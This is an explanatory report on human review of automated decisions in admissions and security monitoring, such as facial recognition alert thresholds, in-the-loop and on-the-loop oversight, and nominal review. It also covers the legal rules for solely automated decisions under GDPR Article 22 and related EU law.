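# Human review of automated decisions in public admissions and security monitoring

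## What human review means and which decisions it applies to

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines the decision and can change it. An automated decision is a conclusion about a person that software produces, or that follows directly from its output, such as a low mark on a university application or a match between a face in a crowd and a photograph on a police list. Many laws and institutional rules require this review before the result takes effect. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and 20 of them restrict or forbid decisions that a machine makes alone.

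This report covers two fields. One is the award of school and university places, and the other is security monitoring, meaning face recognition in public places, passenger screening, weapon detection, the surveillance of students and the monitoring of exams. An admissions office works for months on files that applicants chose to send. A guard who receives a weapon alert may have seconds to respond, and the person on the screen may not know that any software is running. But the automated systems are much the same in both fields, and they need not involve AI. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, also counts systems that follow fixed rules.

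### How a score becomes a decision

Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, changed how it reads application essays after receiving a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. Two members of staff used to score each applicant's essays on a 12-point scale. Now, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), one person and one AI model score each essay, and a second person reads it only if the two scores differ by more than two points. Previously, a third person read an essay only if the two human scores differed by more than four points, so a smaller disagreement now brings in another reader. Staff still make the admission decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the university trained the model on past essays and the scoring rubric, and uses it only to confirm the human reader's score.

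An older system, GRADE, had more influence over how staff spent their time. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin fully adopted it for PhD admissions in 2013. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) explain that the program turned each file into a list of numbers, x, covering grades, test scores, previous universities and the text of recommendation letters. It then estimated the probability of admission as 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)), where w is a set of weights learned from the committee's past decisions. The result was therefore a forecast of the committee's decision, which is not quite the same as a measure of the applicant.

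GRADE converted that probability into a score from 0 to 5, the scale human reviewers used. Applicants near the boundary got full reviews, which typically took 10 to 30 minutes each. Reviewers quickly checked the apparently hopeless and outstanding files to confirm the forecast. Full reviews per applicant fell by 71%. A person still looked at every file, and the department told reviewers to watch for publications and awards, which the model did not use. This instruction was sensible but presumably hard to follow in a quick check. The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, Texas Standard reported.

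The police example is facial recognition. *Live facial recognition*, the College of Policing's national guidance for British forces, divides the process into six stages. Police first compile a watchlist of people they are looking for, and software converts each photograph into a numerical template. A camera films people as they pass, and the software finds each face in the picture, makes a template of it and compares that with the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system generates an alert, and trained staff look at it and decide what to do. A statement to the UK Parliament divides the officer's part into three successive judgements: whether the alert is reasonable, whether to approach the person, and what action to take.

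During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). People could not compare that many faces themselves, so human reviewers look almost only at those who trigger an alert.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

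Whoever sets the threshold is balancing two kinds of error. In face recognition, a false alert flags someone who is not on the watchlist, and a missed alert fails to flag someone who is. The equivalents in admissions are rejecting someone who merited a place and admitting someone who did not. The parallel is imperfect because merit is partly a matter of judgement, while whether a face belongs to a person on the watchlist is a matter of fact.

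Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but can make the system miss more people on the watchlist. Immigration Enforcement, a branch of the UK Home Office, uses these cameras at ports, mainly to find people returning in breach of a deportation order. Its *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) gives figures from tests by the National Physical Laboratory. At a threshold of 0.60, with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the system recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past and raised a false alert on about one in 6,000 of the others. With 1,000 faces on the list, false alerts fell to one in 60,000 because each passer-by had fewer people to resemble. The laboratory found no false alerts at 0.64, the threshold Immigration Enforcement uses.

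A false alert rate of one in 6,000 would produce about 500 false alerts among three million passers-by, and Immigration Enforcement's ceiling of one in 1,000 would permit 3,000. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports far fewer in London, with false alerts for 10 people in a year from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. The news site South West Londoner gives a rate of 0.56% for 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. Both can be right if the force is counting false alerts as a share of faces and the news site is counting them as a share of alerts. The share of alerts is the relevant figure for somebody an officer has just approached, and on that reading seven in eight alerts were wrong in 2020.

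A reviewer who sees only alerts can catch false alerts but not missed matches. When the software misses a wanted person, it generates no alert for an officer to review, and it deletes that person's biometric data, as it does for everyone it does not match. Essay scoring has a milder version of this gap, because no second person reads an essay that the human reader and the model both undervalue by a similar amount.

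Errors in admissions and security monitoring differ mainly in whether the harm can be repaired. A university that has wrongly refused an applicant can sometimes reopen the file and offer the place, perhaps a term or a year late, but nobody can undo a police stop. South West Londoner reported that officers held Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had wrongly flagged, for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. If officers arrive armed because the alert concerned a gun, the person may be hurt before anyone checks the picture again. Errors in the other direction also harm people. A missed weapon may enter a school, and an applicant who lost a place to someone wrongly admitted will probably never learn of it.

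### In the loop, on the loop and after the fact

Human review of automated decisions can take three forms. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. After-the-fact review happens when someone appeals or complains about a decision that has already taken effect.

Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, so Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. The difference is easy to miss in practice. An older, widely cited scale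 of automation places a system that acts once its operator approves next to one that gives its operator a short time to object, and Baum and Laux draw the line between those two steps. When the reviewer is ill, distracted or overloaded, cases pile up if the system needs approval, but decisions go ahead if the reviewer only has a chance to object.

Human review can apply to some decisions in a process and not to others. A camera system raises an alert without a police officer, but only an officer can stop someone. British Transport Police (2026) has committed to having a human always decide whether to engage with a possible match. The final admissions decision at Virginia Tech also requires a person, but the gap between two scores determines whether a second reader sees an essay.

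The timing of a review matters only relative to when the decision takes effect. If a university holds all its offers and refusals until a committee has reviewed them, the committee can still prevent a wrong one, even weeks later. Baum and Laux treat this as real-time oversight with a delay. Someone who reads last week's logs can improve only future decisions. Baum and Laux also recognise oversight in advance, where a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on the results. Choosing a threshold of 0.64 would be an example. An appeal fits their scheme awkwardly because it reopens one past decision instead of correcting a running process.

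Each position has a weakness. A person in the loop can stop an error before it reaches anyone, but tends to rubber-stamp decisions when the volume is high, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A person on the loop preserves the system's speed but must stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong, which people do badly. After-the-fact review can restore a place or clear a name, but it depends on the affected person knowing that a decision was made and having the stamina to contest it. It also comes too late to prevent a stop in the street.

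A common proposal is to match the level of human oversight to the stakes. The EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and allows lighter arrangements where it is low. This works well enough for admissions, where a university can take more time over borderline or vulnerable applicants. It is harder to apply to security alerts, because the most serious ones often leave the least time for review.

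In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the phrase "human in the loop" altogether. The image comes from control engineering, where signals flow from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back. They argue that a decision about an applicant has no such return path, and that the phrase mainly serves to make a system sound safe. They would rather ask what the people involved can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. Their objection is strong against the phrase as a slogan but weaker against Baum and Laux, who tie it to a definite question about cause. Answering that question shows only whether the system waits for a person, and Baum and Laux stress that it doesn't show whether the person does the job well.

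### Reviewing a case and supervising a system

An officer who compares two photographs is reviewing one case. Somebody also has to judge whether the whole system is working, which requires different information. Immigration Enforcement assigns the two tasks to different people. An engagement officer assesses each alert. A commander reviews the whole deployment every two hours, including its legality and the system's performance, and can suspend or end it. The College of Policing likewise wants forces to separate strategic oversight, the authorisation of a deployment and command on the ground.

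Supervision can reveal things that reviewing individual cases cannot. Since missed alerts leave no record, Immigration Enforcement measures them by putting volunteers on a test watchlist, sending them past the cameras and counting how many the system recognises. Supervision can also reveal patterns across cases. Eight of the 10 false alerts in London involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, which is fair for 10 cases. But an officer handling any one of those alerts could not have seen that there was an imbalance to question.

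Supervision does little for the individual in front of the camera, because a system can stay well under its permitted false alert rate and still be wrong about a particular person. Green similarly distinguishes oversight of a single prediction from what he calls institutional oversight, in which an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence and public approval.

### Absent review and nominal review

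Review can fail because nobody looks at the result before it takes effect, or because somebody looks, or at least signs, and it makes no difference. The second failure is nominal review, which exists on paper but in practice approves whatever the system produces. The two failures may feel identical to the person refused or stopped, but they need different remedies. An institution can add a reviewer where there was none, but another signature doesn't fix nominal review. The reviewer needs whatever was missing, which might be time, information, competence or the authority to say no. Review by someone who has all four, before the result takes effect, is meaningful human involvement, a phrase for which data protection law has its own test.

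The causal taxonomy shows why nominal review is easily mistaken for real review. A clerk who must click "approve" before each decision takes effect is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, even if the clerk never rejects a case. Green worries that such arrangements give agencies a false sense of security, leading them to adopt systems they would otherwise have questioned.

In England in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS reports that the group lacked the authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In Durham, where police used a program to rate suspects' risk of reoffending, officers had the final say but frequently followed the program's rating anyway, according to the EDPS. It treats this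 as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

Frequent agreement does not prove that review is nominal, however. A reviewer who approves 99 results in 100 may not be checking them, or the system may be right 99 times. Telling these apart requires looking at cases in which the system was wrong. Of the 10 people falsely flagged in London, officers left four alone, spoke to six for under five minutes each, and arrested nobody. The officers therefore caught all 10 errors before making an arrest, but only four before making a stop, because they reviewed the other six matches by talking to the people in the street. Ten cases are too few to yield a rate, but the police can at least make this count because they record false alerts. An admissions office could do something similar only by logging each time a reader overrode a score and later checking who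 had been right, which is harder to establish for an essay than for a face.

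## The arguments for requiring a human, and the objections

People defend human review on five grounds. A reviewer may catch the software's errors, or notice that a general rule doesn't fit a particular case. A reviewer can also give the person a hearing, explain the result in terms the person can challenge, and answer for it afterwards. The argument about errors depends much more on reviewers' accuracy than the others do, which matters because software is often arguably more accurate.

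Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes the fullest case against requiring a human. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the possible grounds for a legal right to a human decision and finds that none justifies a general right. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, sees strong points on both sides in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (Sales, 2023). He lists four benefits of automation: it is quicker and cheaper, it can be more accurate, it can leave a record for later review, and it applies rules consistently. The drawbacks he lists are opacity, bad decisions, and the loss of empathy and respect when a machine replaces an official.

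### Catching errors

The argument from errors assumes that software makes mistakes, that a human reviewer can recognise them, and that the reviewer will not overturn many correct results. Huq retells a case that makes this argument attractive. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Software can also repeat an error across many cases. In Australia, a system nicknamed "robo-debt" averaged people's income data to work out whether they had been overpaid benefits, and it issued many debts that people did not owe.

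Software makes mistakes, but Huq questions whether human reviewers improve on it. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which freed judges to depart from what Huq calls a very elementary algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial gaps. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk score's predictions less accurate by overriding it. Tiredness and mood affect people but not programs, and no official can compare a new file with every earlier one.

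The sentencing example is weaker than it looks because those judges were exercising discretion, not checking for mistakes, and Huq concedes that a disparity doesn't by itself prove a fault. The probation studies are more relevant. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply to the wider claim that human failings justify automation by arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that are left out when comparing humans with machines. Human failings can also persist after automation. Sales mentions research suggesting that essay markers are prejudiced against turns of phrase that signal a student's social group, and a model trained on their marks could learn the same prejudice.

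None of this shows that reviewers catch more errors than they introduce. The argument needs that result, and only measurement can supply it.

### The case nobody foresaw

People write rules before they know all the cases. Software applies its rule only to the kinds of facts its designers chose to include, so a fact they left out cannot affect the result. A person can notice such a fact and make an exception.

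Under English public law, an official with a discretionary power may adopt a policy, but may not refuse to listen to someone who asks for an exception. Lawyers call that refusal fettering one's discretion, and the usual authority is *British Oxygen*, a House of Lords case. Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, infers that a public body may act unlawfully if it automates a discretionary decision without oversight by the person who holds the power. A German statute similarly forbids officials to fully automate a decision that leaves them room for judgement, as Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer explain in Zußner and colleagues' *Case 3* (2026), which compares how different legal systems would treat a teacher whom an algorithm had sent to the wrong school.

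A British tax case shows how data can leave out a fact. A taxpayer entered a loss in a blank space on his return instead of in the box the tax authority thought correct. The authority argued that the return was inaccurate, partly because its computer read each box separately, without context. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2021 because the return's meaning did not change when a computer read it.

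But consistency is also a form of fairness. If two applicants have the same record and only one gets a place because a sympathetic reader saw the file, the other has a real grievance. Huq also argues that where the law specifies which facts count, a reviewer can't consider others. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour, for example, makes only speed relevant, whereas an instruction to "drive reasonably" doesn't specify which facts matter. If the data omit something relevant, Huq would rather add it for everyone than rely on the people who complain.

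This argument is persuasive for closed rules, but the ban on fettering concerns discretion. A school that ranks children by distance from its gate has little discretion, while a university choosing among well-qualified applicants has a great deal. Sales acknowledges that courts increasingly value consistently applied policies, though an authority still may not pursue consistency "at the expense of the merits of individual cases". Correcting the data would also come too late for the applicant who has just been refused.

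The argument requires only that someone can consider exceptions, not that someone read every file. Sales suggests using software to flag the cases that need a closer look. That would help with borderline scores, but software cannot flag a circumstance it has no data about, so applicants need some way to raise such circumstances themselves.

### A hearing, and treatment as an individual

On this argument, the state should treat people as capable of explaining themselves and judge them on their own conduct, not on the record of people who resemble them. Only another person can listen to them in the relevant sense. Sales cites Lord Hoffmann's view that one purpose of a fair hearing is to avoid a "sense of injustice". In his 2025 speech, Sales adds that models built on the idea that past behaviour is the best guide to the future do not account for people's capacity to change.

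Huq doubts that dignity is a reason to prefer a human decision-maker. A benefits claimant may face a stranger who ranks her in minutes, discusses her failings aloud and perhaps dislikes her. Some people would rather deal with a machine. The wish for a human listener may also be particular to our time. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, public preference may eventually shift towards AI. Human officials also generalise, as machines do. Seat-belt laws and school vaccination rules are based on facts about populations, and few people find this insulting.

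Huq accepts that group statistics are worse evidence for some purposes than for others. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of those odds, while a friend walking past sees that it is blue. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed otherwise if the screen had been another colour. Huq concludes that statistical evidence is good enough for predictions but a poor basis for penalties, because penalties deter people only if they depend on what those people actually did.

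The same distinction applies to admissions and exams. Estimating how well an applicant will do on a course is a prediction, while an accusation of cheating concerns a past act. Software that flags a student for moving like earlier cheats gives only a probability that the student cheated, whereas a recording of the student reading from a hidden phone is evidence about that student. Somebody should look for that kind of evidence before the student is penalised.

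The objection about the brusque official is mostly an objection to bad hearings. People who prefer the machine can decline an optional hearing, whereas people who want to be heard cannot arrange one for themselves if none is offered. The need for a hearing also depends on the stakes. Sales doubts that an automatic fine for parking on a double yellow line offends anyone's dignity, provided the driver can challenge it and plead special circumstances. Few drivers bring such a challenge. Losing a university place or being stopped by the police is more serious than a parking fine.

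### Reasons that someone can contest

To challenge a refusal, a person needs to know the real reasons for it, not an explanation made up afterwards. A machine-learning system finds statistical associations, and even its designers may be unable to say why it scored one applicant below another. Some therefore argue that someone who understood the case must have made or adopted the decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, and include university admissions among the uses that call for it.

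English law supports this only in part. Sales says that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. The duty arises from statute, from the judicial character of a decision, or from fairness in the circumstances. Where it arises, judges are wary of reasons first given after a challenge, and Sales thinks they should be equally wary when an official cannot explain what the system did.

Huq replies that human minds are opaque as well. Officials often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone or an appeal court refuses to take a case. Huq argues that people supply the reasons for automated decisions early, when they choose the data and decide what the system should predict. Another program may explain a result better than an official could.

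That reply conflates the reasons for a rule with the reasons for a particular decision. A university may have an excellent reason for giving grades a certain weight, but an applicant can't learn from it whether the university recorded her grades correctly or what counted against her. A program could explain this to her, and if it did so accurately, the argument for requiring a human would be weaker. She would still need someone with the power to accept that the explanation reveals a mistake. Austrian law makes a similar distinction at the appeal stage. In *Case 3*, Matthias Zußner writes that an administrative court could not simply adopt an algorithm's result and would have to give its own reasons for the outcome.

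A reviewer's signature does not guarantee that the reviewer understood the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI for rulings on unemployment benefits. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, analyses the claim and recommends a result. A human referee then reviews the recommendation and signs it. The aim is to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagrees rewrites the document, and the agency investigates the discrepancy, which gives a busy referee some reason to agree. The claimant therefore receives reasons signed by a person who may have spent only five minutes on the case.

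### Someone to answer for the decision

The last argument is that when Parliament or the constitution gives a power to a particular person or body, that person or body must answer for its use. An official who lets software take the decision keeps the title but has given the power to something that cannot appear before a court or resign.

Courts have sometimes taken this very literally. In one British case that Sales describes, the tax authority's computer had issued a £100 penalty for a late return. A tribunal held in 2017 that the penalty was not permissible because the law required an officer to decide. Parliament later changed the law. An Australian court held that a letter generated by the tax office's computer was not a decision at all, because nobody had gone through a mental process of reaching a conclusion. This ruling hurt the taxpayer, because it left an official free to make a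 less generous decision later.

These cases also suggest the objection that legislators can authorise a computer to act and hold the agency responsible, without anyone handling the individual case. A judgment from Tallinn in July 2023 took roughly this approach to school places. In *Case 3*, Katrin Nyman-Metcalf reports that the court held the authority responsible for correct placements whatever tools it used. The authority was also responsible for setting the algorithm's task, which in this case seemed to put schools' interest in an even spread of pupils ahead of the children's interests.

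Answerability requires an identifiable official who can find out what happened and put it right, but not necessarily a reviewer for every decision. Adding a reviewer can obscure responsibility if the reviewer takes the blame for a threshold that someone more senior chose. A further question is which body must pay when a decision causes harm.

### What review costs

According to Sales, more human involvement reduces the risk of rigid decisions but gives up some of the savings that justified automation. At 10 minutes each, the low end for a full review at Texas, reading all of Virginia Tech's 57,622 first-year applications would take roughly 9,600 hours, or more than five years of one person's full-time work. Applicants pay for this through fees and the public through taxes. Everyone also waits longer for an answer, including the majority whose result was right.

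Huq borrows the phrase "undue process" for safeguards that do more harm than good to the people they are meant to protect. Restricting review to those who appeal only partly solves the problem, because wealth, education and confidence influence who appeals, and some people who were correctly refused will appeal and win. Huq calls these people the Elizabeth Taylors, in contrast to Catherine. When places or funds are limited, their success takes a place or money from someone else.

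Sales proposes a compromise in which a dissatisfied person fills in a longer form, the system processes the case again, and an official takes it only if the person is still unhappy. This would save staff time, though each extra form probably discourages the people with the least stamina. Cost is a good reason to concentrate human review on serious decisions, but a weak reason to have no human review at all.

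### A system that makes fewer errors

The hardest test for all five arguments is a system that demonstrably makes fewer errors than the officials it replaces. Suppose that among 10,000 applications the officials used to get 800 wrong, and the new system gets 500 wrong. A reviewer now checks every result, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share w of the 9,500 right ones. The number of errors becomes

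500 − 500c + 9,500w.

Review reduces errors only if w is smaller than c/19. Reviewers who correct 40% of the system's mistakes add more errors than they remove if they overturn more than 2.1% of its correct results. That limit falls as the system improves, and would be 0.4% if the system got only 100 wrong.

Review can reduce the total number of errors much more easily when most outputs are wrong. If seven in eight face recognition alerts are false, a reviewer who catches 40% of the false ones lowers the total even while dismissing every true one. The police would hardly call that a success, but it counts as an improvement under the formula, which weighs all errors equally. People may reasonably disagree about how many missed suspects are as bad as one needless stop.

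The argument from errors fails here unless there is evidence that reviewers improve accuracy. Sales cites research which found Durham's program for predicting reoffending more accurate than experienced police officers. Officers who habitually followed its rating may therefore have made fewer wrong predictions than they would have made alone, even if their independent judgement was weak.

The argument from unforeseen cases still partly holds, because a system with few errors overall may get nearly every unusual case wrong. If the 500 mistakes affect most of the applicants whose schooling was interrupted by illness, a person might notice a problem that doesn't show in the average.

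Greater accuracy in automated systems weakens the arguments about being heard, reasons and answerability less, because none of them assumes that people are more accurate. If a refused applicant is told only that the system makes fewer mistakes than the old committee, she still cannot point out that her file contains another student's grades, and she still does not know why she was refused or who can reverse the decision.

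These three arguments support a narrower requirement than a human in the loop for every decision. Under Dutch law, one alternative, Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink explain in *Case 3* that people have no general right to a human check before an automated decision. If the person objects, however, the authority must reconsider the decision in full, and the premise is that only people can do this. Adam-Prassl (2026) goes further in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concluding that the European right to a human decision "has failed on all counts". He would add human involvement before, after and above the loop. This seems sensible for admissions, provided a successful appeal can still lead to a place, but less so for street stops.

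If an institution keeps hearings, some will replace a correct result with a wrong one. It could limit these errors by letting reviewers reopen a case only for new facts, a faulty record or a circumstance the system did not take into account.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. This would do more than individual appeals to correct faults that affect thousands of people. But Huq says machines should not decide where there is nothing definite to predict or where the decision involves moral judgement. That excludes much of selective admissions, and GRADE only predicted what a committee would decide. A university that claims its system makes fewer errors should first say what it counts as an error.

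### The Italian teachers

Italian courts weighed several of these arguments in disputes over the Ministry of Education's use of an algorithm to place teachers around the country. In the case decided in T.A.R. Lazio's *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), a ruling by the regional administrative court in Rome, the algorithm had assigned teachers to areas they had not requested or had listed only as a fallback. Nicotra and Varone (2019) describe the question before the courts as whether the size and complexity of a procedure could justify handing it to a wholly impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases. The Rome court thought they could not, because the administration would in effect be abandoning its function.

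The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, was more welcoming to automation. In *Sentenza n. 2270* (April 2019), it found for teachers who had contested their postings, but it did not object to the use of an algorithm as such. It treated the algorithm as a rule, which people must be able to understand and judges must be able to test for logic and reasonableness. In *Sentenza 8472/2019*, issued that December, the court said that public bodies should in principle be encouraged to use computerised procedures, according to AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo*.

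Carloni's *I principi della legalità algoritmica* draws three principles from this case law: transparency, non-discrimination and "non-exclusivity", which means that the algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision. In the Italian part of *Case 3*, Stefano D'Ancona traces non-exclusivity to the April ruling. He says the courts require the responsible official to check the algorithm's decision and then confirm or reject it. To reject a result, the official needs enough information to see that it is wrong and enough authority to overrule it.

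D'Ancona connects the court's requirement with participation and reasons. The court did not base it on a belief that officials place teachers more accurately. If no official has assessed the case, he notes, a judge hearing the challenge becomes the first human to do so. He also cites a later ruling from Naples, under which the court must then be able to examine every part of the automated process, or the decision fails on both counts.

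The principle is hard to apply because postings depend on one another. An official who moves one teacher to a better school may have to displace someone else, and checking a single result could mean rerunning much of the procedure.

In a 2025 ruling quoted by Benelli (2025), the Council of State distinguishes algorithmic decisions from tools that only support decisions that remain strictly with people. The Nevada process, in which a referee has five minutes to review a finished draft, could fit either category.

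## When the law counts a decision as solely automated

Data protection law makes a distinction similar to the Council of State's. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" but not decisions that people make with the help of software. An institution therefore needs to know how much a person must do for a decision not to count as solely automated.

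*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. A 1995 EU directive turned this into a more general right, and the GDPR has carried it forward since May 2018.

### The three elements of Article 22

Article 22 applies only to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect.

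The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the EU Court of Justice reads the word broadly. A decision doesn't require a formal letter or ruling, so closing an account or leaving a name off a shortlist can count. The software doesn't have to use AI, or even profile anyone. The Article 29 Working Party, through which national privacy regulators issued joint guidance until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018, gave the example of speeding fines that rest on camera evidence alone.

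The word "solely" in Article 22 causes the most difficulty. Under the Working Party's guidelines, revised in 2018, a decision that gets only nominal review is still solely automated, so an institution cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee click a button. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Nominal review is harder to prove than a missing reviewer, because a diagram of the process will not show whether the reviewer reads cases before approving them.

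A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority refuses a benefit. A "similarly significant" effect is vaguer. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The Working Party added decisions that affect access to education, such as university admissions, so refusing an applicant a place almost certainly qualifies. Among security decisions, an arrest plainly qualifies, but a guard's brief question at a gate probably doesn't.

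### Exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. The Working Party and later the Court of Justice read this as a prohibition, so an institution can break the rule even if nobody objects or complains.

An institution may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the institution must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Rijo adds that Article 22 is stricter about special category data, meaning sensitive details such as ethnicity or health. Software may base a decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents or a substantial public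 interest justifies it.

Public bodies will mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. School authorities rarely allocate places by contract, and an applicant who has no other way to apply can hardly consent freely. Under this exception, legislators can allow software to allocate school places, and the safeguards they write will determine how much human review a family gets. Article 22's prohibition encourages institutions to involve a person in decisions, but it protects people less here than its reputation suggests because the exceptions can leave them with review only after the decision.

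People can make little use of that review if they don't know what happened. Other articles of the GDPR entitle them to learn that an automated decision exists and to receive meaningful information about its logic. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held, in case C-203/22, that the institution must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the institution claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which decides what the person may see. Three months later, according to Rijo, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

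### The rule for police

When police forces use personal data to prevent or investigate crime, they are covered by the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 EU law, rather than the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

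Article 11 is stricter than Article 22 because it does not allow a contract or consent to justify a solely automated decision. It also forbids such decisions when they are based on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify a face, unless suitable safeguards are in place. It bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. Article 11 is narrower in one respect, because it covers a legal effect only if that effect is adverse.

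A face recognition alert probably falls outside the prohibition if an officer really assesses it before approaching anyone. The rules for the same camera may also differ depending on who uses it. A school that monitors its own pupils is normally subject to the GDPR, while a police force searching for a suspect in the street is subject to the national law that implements the directive.

### When a score is already the decision

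Many institutions buy scores from a company and then make their own decisions. Until December 2023, the company could argue that it made no decisions itself. Case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, ended that argument. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had reached that score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept secret the weights it gave to different facts. It said its customers made the decisions.

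The Court of Justice held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the person or body that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The Court wanted to close a gap: if only the lender's decision counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

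The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score to meet this test. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, so this was an easy case. Frequent agreement between scores and lenders' decisions is also weak evidence of how strongly lenders rely on the scores, for the same reason that it doesn't prove a review is nominal.

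The ruling could reach admissions if a company scores recorded interviews and a university follows its ranking closely. The company would then share responsibility under Article 22, and an applicant could ask it directly for an explanation. The ruling concerned contracts, but Article 22 also covers decisions that public bodies make under statute, and the same gap would appear there. It is less certain how far the reasoning extends to police alerts under the Law Enforcement Directive.

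### The Uber fine

The largest recent penalty for automated decisions was against Uber. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and failing to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the deactivation became permanent if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

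The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) describes the penalty as the second-largest ever under European privacy law.

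The authority treated these decisions as fully automated, so the case illustrates a lack of human review and doesn't establish how much review would have been enough. Uber has ended the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The fine came in August 2026 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, which is a long wait for a driver who lost an income. Public bodies are less exposed to fines of this size because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators can fine its public authorities.

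### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The draft would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. It would keep the three exceptions but make the one for contracts easier to use. At present a regulator can argue that full automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if a person could have taken the same decision. The draft would rule out that argument.

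Member states negotiate their position in the Council of the EU. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. In April the Council's Presidency, the member state that chairs the talks, put back a milder amendment. According to the Council's explanatory note to that draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the article would remain a prohibition with the same limited exceptions and would still refer to a right. The point about contracts would move into recital 38. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create rules.

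National ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The April note is a guide to the Council's approach to Article 22, but the talks ran for another six months, so the wording agreed in October may differ.

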